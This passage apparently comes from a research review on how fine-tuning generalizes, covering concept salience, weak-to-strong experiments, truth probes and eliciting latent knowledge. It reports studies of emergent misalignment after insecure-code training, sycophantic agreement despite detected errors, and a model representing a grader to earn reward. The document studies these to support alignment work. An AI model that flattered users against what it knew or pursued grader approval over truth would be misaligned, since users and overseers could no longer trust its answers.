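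None of these tests can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator that imitates experts. Every hard question in them has an answer that some expert knew and wrote down, so a model that learned to predict what an expert would say would score as well as one that learned to say what is true. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific questions.

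## Experiments that alter the representation

The experiments so far have mostly varied the labels and taken the pretrained model as given. A student may generalize well in these experiments because it had a prominent representation of the intended concept, or because it was a better model in other ways. A more direct test keeps the labels the same, changes what the model represents, and checks whether this changes the result of fine-tuning. Researchers have changed representations by varying the amount of pretraining, by copying one model's activations into another, and by blocking a concept during fine-tuning.

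### More pretraining, same labels

Warstadt and colleagues gave models 20 tasks that required a choice between a grammatical rule and a surface rule that fitted the labels equally well. The tasks paired four grammatical features with five surface features. To measure how strongly each model preferred the surface rule, they replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training sentences with sentences on which the two rules disagreed, labeled these by the grammatical rule, and looked for the point at which the model switched to that rule.

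Models pretrained on more text needed fewer helpful sentences to switch from the surface feature to the grammatical one. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched at between 0.3 and 1 percent helpful sentences, and models pretrained on a billion words switched at between 0.1 and 0.3 percent. Models pretrained on only a million words never switched completely, while the public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion, had partly switched even without helpful sentences. In one task, the grammatical feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was title case. The public version needed 10 helpful sentences in 10,000 to follow the verb, and the models pretrained on 100 million and a billion words needed 100.

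These figures express prominence as an amount of evidence, and they depend on the competing feature. Most models ignored sentence length even when it fitted every label, but they strongly preferred title case to grammar. Even when the presence of the word "the" matched every label, the public version usually ignored it and followed the form of a verb instead.

Yao and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining in a weak-to-strong experiment. They took 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from successive stages of pretraining, and trained each student checkpoint on 4,000 comparisons labeled by a much smaller supervisor, such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints were no more accurate than their supervisor. Later checkpoints were more accurate than the supervisor, but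 their accuracy fluctuated without much further improvement. The OLMo results showed the same pattern. Because the labels came from the same supervisor throughout, the change must have come from the student.

However, pretraining changes several things at once. A model trained on more text has a clearer concept of a helpful reply, but it also has more concepts overall and presumably a better representation of the mistakes a small model makes. Neither experiment can show which of these changes made the difference. To find out, researchers need models that represent the same text differently despite having trained on it for the same length of time.

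### Copying one model's representation into another

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, produced such models by repeating one pretraining run 278 times and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models were small transformers, and their training text described a world of 5,175 cities. A typical line gave the distance between two cities identified only by number. The text never included the cities' locations, so a model could learn the map only from the relations between cities.

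Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to report the angle between the line joining two of them and the line joining the other two. In every training question, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups. A model could fit the training questions with two separate maps, but it needed a single shared map to answer the mixed ones. The training data was ambiguous, like Warstadt's, but all the labels were correct.

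The final pretraining losses of the 278 models were within 5 percent of each other. Their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent, counting answers within 10 degrees as correct. Random guessing scores about 6 percent, and Yang and Park treat anything up to 20.5 percent as a failure to generalize. By that standard 216 of the models failed, although the median model scored 89 percent on questions like those in training. To check that the results were not due to chance in fine-tuning, they fine-tuned each of 43 randomly chosen models ten times. The pretraining seed accounted for 74 percent of the variance. They could not trace a good result to the starting weights or to the data order alone.

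The next experiment supplied the right representation directly. Throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers added a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the model's activations wherever the city appeared. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 percent. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that every city had a consistent vector but the wrong position, accuracy stayed at 17 percent. The gain therefore came from the cities' correct positions, not from having a consistent vector for each city. These runs used a separate version of the setup, so their scores are comparable only with one another. Models in all three conditions fitted the training questions well but learned different things from the same labels, as the salience explanation predicts.

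Giving a model the true map is a drastic intervention, because the model no longer has to build a map of its own. Yang and Park therefore also transferred representations that other models had learned. They chose one of the best models as a teacher and continued pretraining a poor model with an extra penalty,

$$L = \| h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}}) \|^2,$$

where $h_5$ is the vector of activations after the fifth of the six layers. This pulls the poor model's activations toward the teacher's on ordinary pretraining text. They kept the penalty during fine-tuning. Two poor models, which had scored 10 and 7 percent, rose to 28 and 27 percent.

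For comparison, the researchers trained the same two models to match the teacher's predictions instead of its activations. The predictions became more alike, but both models still scored 7 percent on the mixed questions. Matching predictions five times as strongly raised this to only 11 and 10 percent. Two models can therefore behave almost identically before fine-tuning and still learn different things from the same labels. Measuring salience by prompting can miss such differences, because prompting examines only behavior. On the angle task, all 278 models did no better than chance before fine-tuning, so prompting them with it would not have shown which would generalize.

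The copied representation was fragile. When Yang and Park removed the penalty at the start of fine-tuning, one of the two models reached 20 percent and then fell to 13, and the other stayed at 10. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to degrade the geometry even when the task does not require it to change. Perhaps for this reason, a teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning was a poor predictor of the recipient's score. The correlation between the two was −0.21 in an experiment with 29 teachers. In a larger experiment with 274 teachers and one recipient, the recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher generalized when its own activations were held nearly steady.

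Yang and Park pretrained some models on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalized to questions that mixed the two groups. Training on the missing relations afterwards also failed in all 25 runs. Copying the activations of a teacher model trained on both groups together raised accuracy from 8 to 32 percent. In this small world, at least, fine-tuning relied on a shared representation of the cities that it could not build itself. This supports the claim that labels elicit concepts learned in pretraining, and it suggests that labels may fail when pretraining has not taught the concept.

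The transfer also worked in small language models. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M each exist in ten versions that differ only in their seed. Yang and Park invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on statements of who lived in which city and which country each city was in. For 240 people, the training text also gave the country. The test asked for the country of the other 160, which requires combining two facts. The worst version of Pythia-160M scored 22.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 25.6 percent when a penalty kept its tenth layer close to where it started, and 40.3 percent when the penalty pulled that layer toward the tenth layer of a better version. Pythia-410M showed similar gains at layers 20 and 22 of its 24. Copying early layers added little or nothing, and an earlier attempt with middle layers and heavier penalties had failed.

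These results are the most direct evidence that representation affects generalization. They do not show which property of the representation matters, as Yang and Park acknowledge, so they do not show that it is prominence. They also do not test the competition between truth and approval, because the supervisors made no mistakes. Testing this would require making one of the two concepts less available and seeing whether the student relied on the other instead.

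### Blocking an unwanted concept

In the two-feature model of truth and approval, the most reliable way to keep a student tracking truth was to stop it from representing the rater's verdict. Experiments that remove concepts during fine-tuning come close to testing this on real models. Researchers have mainly studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The insecure code is consistent with both the narrow task and a broadly malicious character, and the fine-tuned model learns some of each.

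Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes CAFT as finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to the unwanted concept and deleting that direction throughout fine-tuning, so that training cannot use it. Someone has to label the concept first. One version finds candidate directions by principal component analysis, and another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features.

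Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a rival method, GRASP, which does not need those labels. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, using a method that stores the whole change to each weight matrix as a separate matrix, $\Delta W$.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in $\Delta W$, which consists of an input direction $v$ and an output direction $u$.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model, start again, and remove that pattern from every later gradient $g$:

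$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top.$$

Unlike CAFT, this method leaves the concept in the model and only prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it. The researchers argue that this is safer because the pretrained model may need the concept for legitimate purposes.

They tested GRASP on a coding model with 32 billion parameters and compared it with CAFT's published results. They also tried a version that blocked gradients the same way but found the direction from labeled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. The percentages of misaligned answers below exclude incoherent ones. The task score is the percentage of held-out coding prompts on which the model wrote insecure code, which its training data taught it to do. This score was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

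| Method | Labels for the unwanted concept | Misaligned answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | Yes | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | Yes | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient blocking, one pass through the data | Yes | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient blocking, two passes | Yes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, three passes | No | 0.0 | 92.3 |

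All of these methods reduced misalignment while the model still learned most of the task, so changing which concepts fine-tuning can use changes how the model generalizes. The two rows for gradient blocking with labels show how such a method can fail. Misalignment had nearly disappeared after one pass but was almost back to its original level after a second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the model found new directions for representing the same character. A concept that a model can represent in several ways is therefore hard to keep out by blocking only one of them.

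Their other experiments give more mixed support for leaving the concept in place. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on subtly bad medical advice. GRASP cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 2.7 to 0.5 percent without affecting how closely the model followed its medical training. Deleting the same direction from the activations when the model answered questions cut misaligned answers to 0.3 percent, but the model then refused many questions and did much worse on the medical task, which favors GRASP. Deleting the direction during fine-tuning left 1.3 percent of answers misaligned but raised the medical score from 2.28 to 2.85 out of 5, so removing the concept did not harm the task in that case.

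They also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on financial advice from Reddit, mostly from politically right-leaning posts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the chance of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 33.6 to 47.3 percent, while GRASP raised it to 39.7 percent. GRASP also led to more substantive financial answers than ordinary fine-tuning did, though they were still worse than the model's answers before any fine-tuning.

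GRASP can find the unwanted concept only if that concept dominates the change that fine-tuning makes. The researchers assume that it pushes every example in the same direction with average strength $\bar\alpha$, while the task pushes in $r$ different directions with total strength $m$. With plenty of data, the match between the pattern GRASP finds and the true one is at least

$$1 - \frac{2m}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r}},$$

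where 1 is a perfect match. If the unwanted push is ten times as strong as the task's and the task has 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96. The assumption is plausible for insecure code, where the vulnerabilities are varied and the malicious character is always the same. It is much less plausible for truth and approval, because the salience explanation supposes that truth, too, is a single prominent concept.

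The two-feature model shows how GRASP can fail. If the labels equal the rater's verdict, ordinary fine-tuning eventually puts all the weight on the verdict, GRASP blocks it, and the second run settles on the truth with a weight of 0.8. If the labels are all correct, the first run puts all the weight on the truth, GRASP blocks that, and the second run teaches the student to follow the rater. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes the two cases. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the pattern and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it. GRASP thus replaces labeling examples with a judgment about one direction, but a person still has to know which concept is unwanted.

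Developers might at least get a list of candidates before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compare the replies that raters preferred with those they rejected and use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that are significantly more common in one group. The developer then decides which of these the model should not learn. The researchers describe four ways to prevent it:

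- They can remove training data in which the concept explains the preference.
- They can add a prompt that asks for the concept during training, so that the model has less reason to make it a permanent habit, and leave the prompt out afterwards.
- They can push the model's activations toward the concept during training, which works for the same reason.
- They can subtract a score for the concept from the reward, giving $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $s$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to subtract.

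To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5 percent of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to teach it traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. All four methods substantially reduced the traits, although filtering individual words was less reliable for traits that affected the whole reply. The researchers had added these traits themselves, so they knew exactly what to look for.

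The mathematical argument treats the reward as a sum of separate concepts and assumes that they are statistically independent, but truth and approval are far from independent. If the reward is the rater's approval and $s$ measures approval accurately, subtracting all of $s$ leaves no reward to learn from. Blocking the representation of approval would still leave a training signal, because the truth predicts most of the rater's verdicts. The two remedies seem interchangeable for a trait like cheerfulness, but they would have opposite results for approval, the case that matters most for the salience explanation.

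### Predicting the result before fine-tuning

Answering the circularity objection requires a measure of salience taken before fine-tuning. The best evidence that one exists comes from Lovering and colleagues. Besides the number strings described earlier, they built 20 small sets of English sentences in which a grammatical rule determined the label and a decoy feature usually accompanied it. In one set, the rule concerned words like "ever", which need a negative context, and the decoy was the presence of a word like "not". Both "No student who was wrong ever resigned" and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" contain a negative word, but only the first is grammatical.

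For each set, they recorded how many sentences of the second kind a model needed in training before it followed the rule almost perfectly. They then compared this number with the description lengths of the rule and the decoy. A longer description means the feature is harder to extract. The table gives the rank correlations with the number of sentences needed.

| Model | Length for the rule | Length for the decoy | Decoy length divided by rule length |
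|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The ratio predicted the outcome better than either length alone, which supports the claim that relative prominence matters. With only 20 sets, correlations weaker than about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. In three of the four models, though, most of the predictive power came from the decoy's length and little from the rule's. The competing concept's prominence also mattered most in the two-feature model, once truth was clearly the more prominent concept. The rule's length may have predicted little partly because the sets used only three grammatical phenomena, so the rules may have varied less than the decoys.

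The same measure works when a model learns from rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if a certain feature was present and in a negative tone otherwise. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to its decoy, the higher the reward on prompts where the two differed. Examples in which the decoy appeared alone taught the model to ignore the decoy, but for most of the harder features they did not teach it to respond to the intended feature.

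These results answer the circularity objection for simple features in models from around 2020. But the researchers calculated the correlations after seeing the results, rather than fixing a threshold first and testing it on new pairs of features. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature.

Linear probes have been less reliable predictors. Yao and colleagues compared the accuracy of a last-layer probe with that of the student trained on weak labels, using the first 50 checkpoints of each model. Probe accuracy accounted for 44 to 90 percent of the variance in the student's accuracy, and evaluation loss accounted for 26 to 45 percent. They conclude that probes are substantially better predictors than loss, but loss did slightly better on one of the four combinations of model and dataset, and it had a higher rank correlation on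 another.

There is also reason to expect a strong correlation whatever the explanation of weak-to-strong generalization, because the student in this experiment was a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. That makes it a kind of probe, trained on weak labels instead of correct ones. The very early checkpoints do badly on both measures, which strengthens the correlation further. The researchers probed only for the concept in the correct labels. They did not measure how well each checkpoint represented the supervisor's mistakes, so their results can't show whether the intended concept was represented more strongly than a rival.

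Yang and Park's 278 models are a harder test because they had all finished the same pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the researchers fitted a probe to read the correct angle from each model's activations. Its accuracy correlated with later performance on the mixed questions at only 0.32, slightly weaker than the correlation of −0.41 for pretraining loss. The tenth of the models with the best probe scores included 7 of the 15 that generalized well, compared with 2 for the tenth with the lowest loss. Selecting models by probe score would still have missed 8 of the 15, and 20 of the 27 selected did not generalize well. Simple summaries of the geometry, such as how many dimensions the activations occupied, had even weaker correlations with performance, none stronger than 0.16.

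The probe did better, at 0.64, when Yang and Park limited how quickly the fifth layer could change during fine-tuning. This fits the idea that salience depends on how little a model has to change. Without the limit, a model with a poor map can reshape its activations until it fits the training labels, but with the limit in place, only models with a suitable map could learn the task. Accuracy on ordinary training-type questions then ranged from 10 to 86 percent, and a cutoff at 70 percent quite reliably separated the models that generalized from the rest.

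This gives developers a test that needs no answers to the hard questions. It requires a fine-tuning run, so it is more an early indication of the result than a measurement of the untouched model. Its success also depended on correct labels. If the labels contained a rater's mistakes and the model already had a prominent representation of the rater's opinions, the model could learn those labels easily without changing much and pass the test for the wrong reason.

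## Whether models represent truth apart from what people believe

A model can report the truth instead of its supervisor's opinion only if it represents the two separately. In the two-feature model of truth and approval, each concept has its own feature by assumption. Researchers have looked for such features in real models, mainly with linear probes. But nearly everyone believes most of the facts a probe can learn from, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either truth or common belief.

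### How researchers build a truth probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first looked for where a model might store its judgment of whether a statement is true. They gave Llama 2 a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and had the model label the claim true or false. Then they replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations at the statement's last word or full stop made the model lean toward "true", so they recorded activations at those positions.

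Their simplest probe needs no training procedure. They averaged the activations for true statements and for false ones and took the difference,

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

A new statement with activations $x$ gets the score $\theta\cdot x$, and a high score counts as "true". In the larger models, this method worked about as well as logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. Probes also transferred between unrelated subjects. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers were over 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a later classifier by Bürger and colleagues, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, was 94 percent accurate on a test set of unambiguous lies and truths.

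The direction also affects what the model does. When Marks and Tegmark added a direction learned from statements about cities to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations on false Spanish translations, the model moved 85 percent of the way to treating them as true. Subtracting it from the activations on true translations moved the model 97 percent of the way to treating them as false.

### Likely text and common belief

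"Paris is in France" is true, widely believed and easy to predict from the words before it. In Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the correlation between truth and the log probability Llama 2 assigned to the text was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish translations. A probe that detected only likely text would do very well on both.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had raised a similar objection earlier in 2023. They found that Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". They also argued that a probe may detect some other feature that correlates with truth in its training data, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify.

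Marks and Tegmark partly answered this by testing negated statements. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. They also trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. It was accurate on the ordinary Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge. Probes trained on both statements and their opposites generalized better than probes trained on statements alone. Llama 2 therefore represents something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

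How clearly a model represents truth depends on its size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark explain such patterns by the relative salience of truth and surface features, where a feature's salience is how much the activations vary along its direction. Truth seems to become more salient relative to surface features as models grow. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) questions how robust this result is, arguing that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

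Negation cannot separate truth from common belief, because people who think that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it is not. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements leave this open. A small calculation shows what such a probe would do with a popular misconception. Let $t$ be the truth of a statement and $b$ whether people believe it, each +1 or −1, and suppose the model stores them along perpendicular unit directions with scales $s_t$ and $s_b$:

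$$x = s_t\,t\,e_t + s_b\,b\,e_b.$$

If $t = b$ for every training statement, the difference in means is $2(s_t e_t + s_b e_b)$, and a new statement scores $2(s_t^2\,t + s_b^2\,b)$. A misconception is false but widely believed ($t=-1$, $b=+1$), so it scores $2(s_b^2 - s_t^2)$. The probe classifies it as true exactly when common belief is more prominent than truth. Training a truth probe on uncontroversial facts and testing it on misconceptions would therefore show which concept is more prominent, at least in this idealized case.

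### A character who answers wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models whose outputs sometimes differed from the truth. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make errors that follow simple rules when it contained the name Bob. On SciQ, Bob accepts an answer if it appears in the accompanying passage. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

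The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, using her answers as labels. Like many labels in this field, these fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to output". The researchers then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct item above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's answers and one that had learned Alice's. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best kind scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one that had learned Alice's. It recovered 75 percent of the gap on average, but only 40 percent on SciQ.

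Training the models to answer wrongly hardly removed their representation of the right answer. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts did nearly as well as one trained on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867). Probes trained on Bob's answers also did not switch to tracking the model's output when Mallen and colleagues tested them on Alice's prompts. So these models seem to represent both the truth and Bob's opinion, whichever character is answering.

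Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, but some in later layers tracked whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe performs almost as well as at its best layer.

Bob is an easier case than a human rater because his rules are simple and the same fine-tuning taught the model both his answers and the correct ones. The experiment shows that a model can distinguish the truth from a wrong opinion, but not whether pretraining alone gives it separate concepts of the two.

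### Other people's beliefs

Stories in which a character may be mistaken are a better guide to what a model picks up without such lessons. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows the story. Attention heads are the model components that carry information from one word to another, and the researchers fitted two linear probes to each head in Mistral-7B-Instruct. One probe predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether Noor would believe it.

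Many heads across most of the layers encoded the truth. Most heads were no better than guessing at the character's belief, although one group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80 percent accuracy. Truth was far more prominent, measured by the number of heads that encoded each concept, but both were present and separable, much as Burns had expected of truth and human opinion.

The model's behavior showed the same imbalance. Mistral correctly identified what the character believed 95 percent of the time when the character had seen the change, but 33 percent of the time when the character had missed it. Zhu and colleagues then altered the activations of the most informative heads. Pushing them toward the character's belief did not help, and accuracy on mistaken characters was 30 percent. Pushing them away from the truth raised it to 49 percent. Pushing them toward "the character believes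 this and it is false" raised it to 66 percent, but lowered accuracy from 95 to 85 percent when the character was right. The researchers suspect that in the first attempt the signal for the truth overpowered the signal for the belief.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two concepts' prominence, and it favors truth. But the model is small by current standards, and truth may not remain more prominent in larger ones. GPT-4 correctly answered 98 percent of the same questions about mistaken characters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up work in which representations of others' beliefs became better and more reliable with model size and with instruction tuning. Also, "truth" in these stories means what the narrator has just said, which a model can track without any information about the real world.

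### What people of an era believed

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested beliefs about the real world. For each of 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin or a generic Athenian chronicler, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light. Their main model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and they built their truth probe from Marks and Tegmark's statements.

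A second probe told the accepted falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95.2 percent accuracy. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine of −0.003. This is weaker evidence than the truth probe's scores, because both groups of statements were false and the second probe could tell them apart without using truth. On the truth probe, statements that were true and accepted at the time averaged +0.41, falsehoods accepted at the time −1.10, and falsehoods rejected at the time −0.97, so falsehoods that had been widely believed did not score as any truer. Truths that people of the era would have rejected did not score significantly lower than truths they accepted, although the researchers had not matched those two groups by topic.

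This test rules out a probe that detects whatever anyone has ever believed, but not one that detects what people believe now, since hardly anyone today believes in the aether. Raters make present-day mistakes, so the test would have to use current misconceptions to cover them.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether playing a character changes what the model represents as true, using a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, Llama identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but the scores of the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When the model asserted one of these beliefs and a user replied that many experts disagreed, it stood by the claim 14 percent of the time. A more thorough form of character training raised the scores by about 0.12, and the model then stood by its claims 62 percent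 of the time.

Training that induced emergent misalignment had an even larger effect. False statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, even though the training data was bad medical advice. The effect of fine-tuning on the concept of truth therefore varies greatly with the data. Ordinary role-play seems to select a character the model already represents and leave its representation of the facts mostly unchanged.

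### Truth and the model's own belief

Even a probe that is unaffected by other people's opinions may detect what the model believes rather than what is true, and the model can be wrong. This would be acceptable in the vault problem, because a direct translator is supposed to report what the predictor represents. But a model may not have one stable belief to report.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that a model could recognize as wrong. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. The researchers let three models continue after such answers and counted how often they took them back. No model retracted more than about 26 percent of its wrong answers.

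Yang and Jia then applied probes trained to separate right from wrong answers on three other question sets, including SciQ. These probes were poor at predicting which of the models' own answers were correct, but much better at predicting which ones the models would retract. Pushing the activations toward "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 percent of their answers, right or wrong, while pushing them toward "correct" made the models retract almost none. They conclude that the probe tracks a momentary belief, which can contradict the answers the same model gives when questioned differently.

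*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied the same probe after a user asked the question again. Qwen2.5-7B got 80 questions wrong both times, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them. A measure of truth should not rise because a model has repeated a mistake. However, the score also rose when the model switched to a right answer and fell when it switched from right to wrong, so the probe also responded to whether the answer was correct. On questions not used to fit the probe, the result held clearly only for Qwen2.5-7B. It had some support in Llama-3-8B and was not confirmed in four other models.

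What a model represents as true also depends on the documents it is trained on. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of invented documents that disagreed about why people use chatbots. In one set, most users want to help others, and in another, most want to exploit them. They had fitted a truth direction to the original model using statements about cities and Spanish words, along with their negations. In each fine-tuned copy, that direction gave higher scores to claims from the copy's own documents than to claims from the rival sets. Because the sets contradict one another, the direction must have favored false claims in at least one copy.

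This bears on Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about common belief. If a truth direction follows what training text asserts, the model may represent a mistake that most writers share as true. It would then have no separate representation of the correct answer to that question, and better labels for other questions would not create one.

### Agreement, approval and other kinds of good

Models often agree with a user's false claim, which is called sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) finds that they do this even when they detect the error. In 12 open models, a small set of attention heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged the statement on its own and when a user pressed it to agree. Switching off these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic answers from 28 to 81 percent, while factual accuracy barely changed, from 69 to 70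 percent. On matters of opinion, the same heads wrote to a direction perpendicular to the one they used for factual errors.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also reports that models have distinct representations for agreeing with a user who is right, agreeing with one who is wrong, and praising the user, and that each can be strengthened or weakened separately. However, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that models differ in how separate such representations are. Agreement on facts and agreement on opinions were more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-3-12B.

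Agreement with a user is close to what a rater might reward, but approval is a broader judgment that an answer is good. Models do not always distinguish between kinds of good. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used 68 sentences in which moral goodness and grammatical correctness varied independently. People's ratings of the two were nearly uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's ratings correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 for grammar to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. In a matching set of sentences that mentioned cheap or expensive objects, its ratings of economic value followed the morality of the scene more closely than the price.

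The overlap also appeared inside the models, both pretrained and instruction-tuned. Moral content distorted judgments of grammar and price, but grammar and price hardly affected moral judgments. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in Qwen's activations, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Deleting the direction had not worked reliably. They suggest that pretraining contributes to the overlap because writers use the word "good" for all of these qualities. Several larger commercial models rated grammar without this confusion, though some still mixed up morality and price. The study did not include truth, but if truth and approval overlapped in a similar way, a probe for one would partly detect the other, and training on one would tend to shift both.

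Some researchers have fitted probes directly to ratings. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) used 1,280 expert-rated summaries to fit probes to models acting as judges. On 320 other summaries, the probes agreed with the experts better than the best predictor built from the judge's output in seven of eight combinations of judge and criterion. The models thus represented more about what experts would approve than could be predicted from their output. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to the difference between the activations for a preferred answer and a rejected one. Both designs mix truth with approval, because experts and other raters tend to prefer accurate answers.

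Anthropic has come closest to probing for approval alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that the company's monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, this kind of reasoning increased during training. Pushing the activations away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward, so the model was using that representation to earn reward. At least one advanced model therefore represents a grader's standards and acts on them, but these results do not show how prominent that concept is compared with truth.

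### From reading a concept to learning it

A probe finds a direction that predicts a concept well, which need not be the direction that changes the model's behavior. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined a whole family of directions between the two,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among statements of the same kind. A small $\lambda$ avoids directions that are noisy for other reasons, which helps a probe. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference in means. The researchers compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, across three models and ten depths, steering worked best nearer the difference in means than probing did in 59 of 60 cases.

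Marks and Tegmark found the same gap between how well a probe classifies statements and how much it changes the model's output. In the test where one probe moved the 13-billion-parameter model 85 percent of the way from false to true, a logistic regression probe trained on the same statements moved it only 33 percent, though the two classified Spanish translations about equally well. The probe for likely text moved it 70 percent, even though it was generally a poor classifier of truth. These results also weaken the evidence from the perpendicular directions that Sturgeon and colleagues found, because two probes can be perpendicular even when the concepts they detect overlap in the directions that affect behavior.

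Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with or without changing a readable concept. When Yang and Jia fine-tuned models to retract wrong answers and stand by right ones, the belief direction they had already found still controlled retraction, and training made it match the facts more closely. Here the labels seem to have worked through an existing concept, as the salience explanation predicts. In Pandey's experiments, training against sycophancy reduced it by 46 to 93 percent in two models, but their representation of error stayed much the same, and the probes transferred as well as before.

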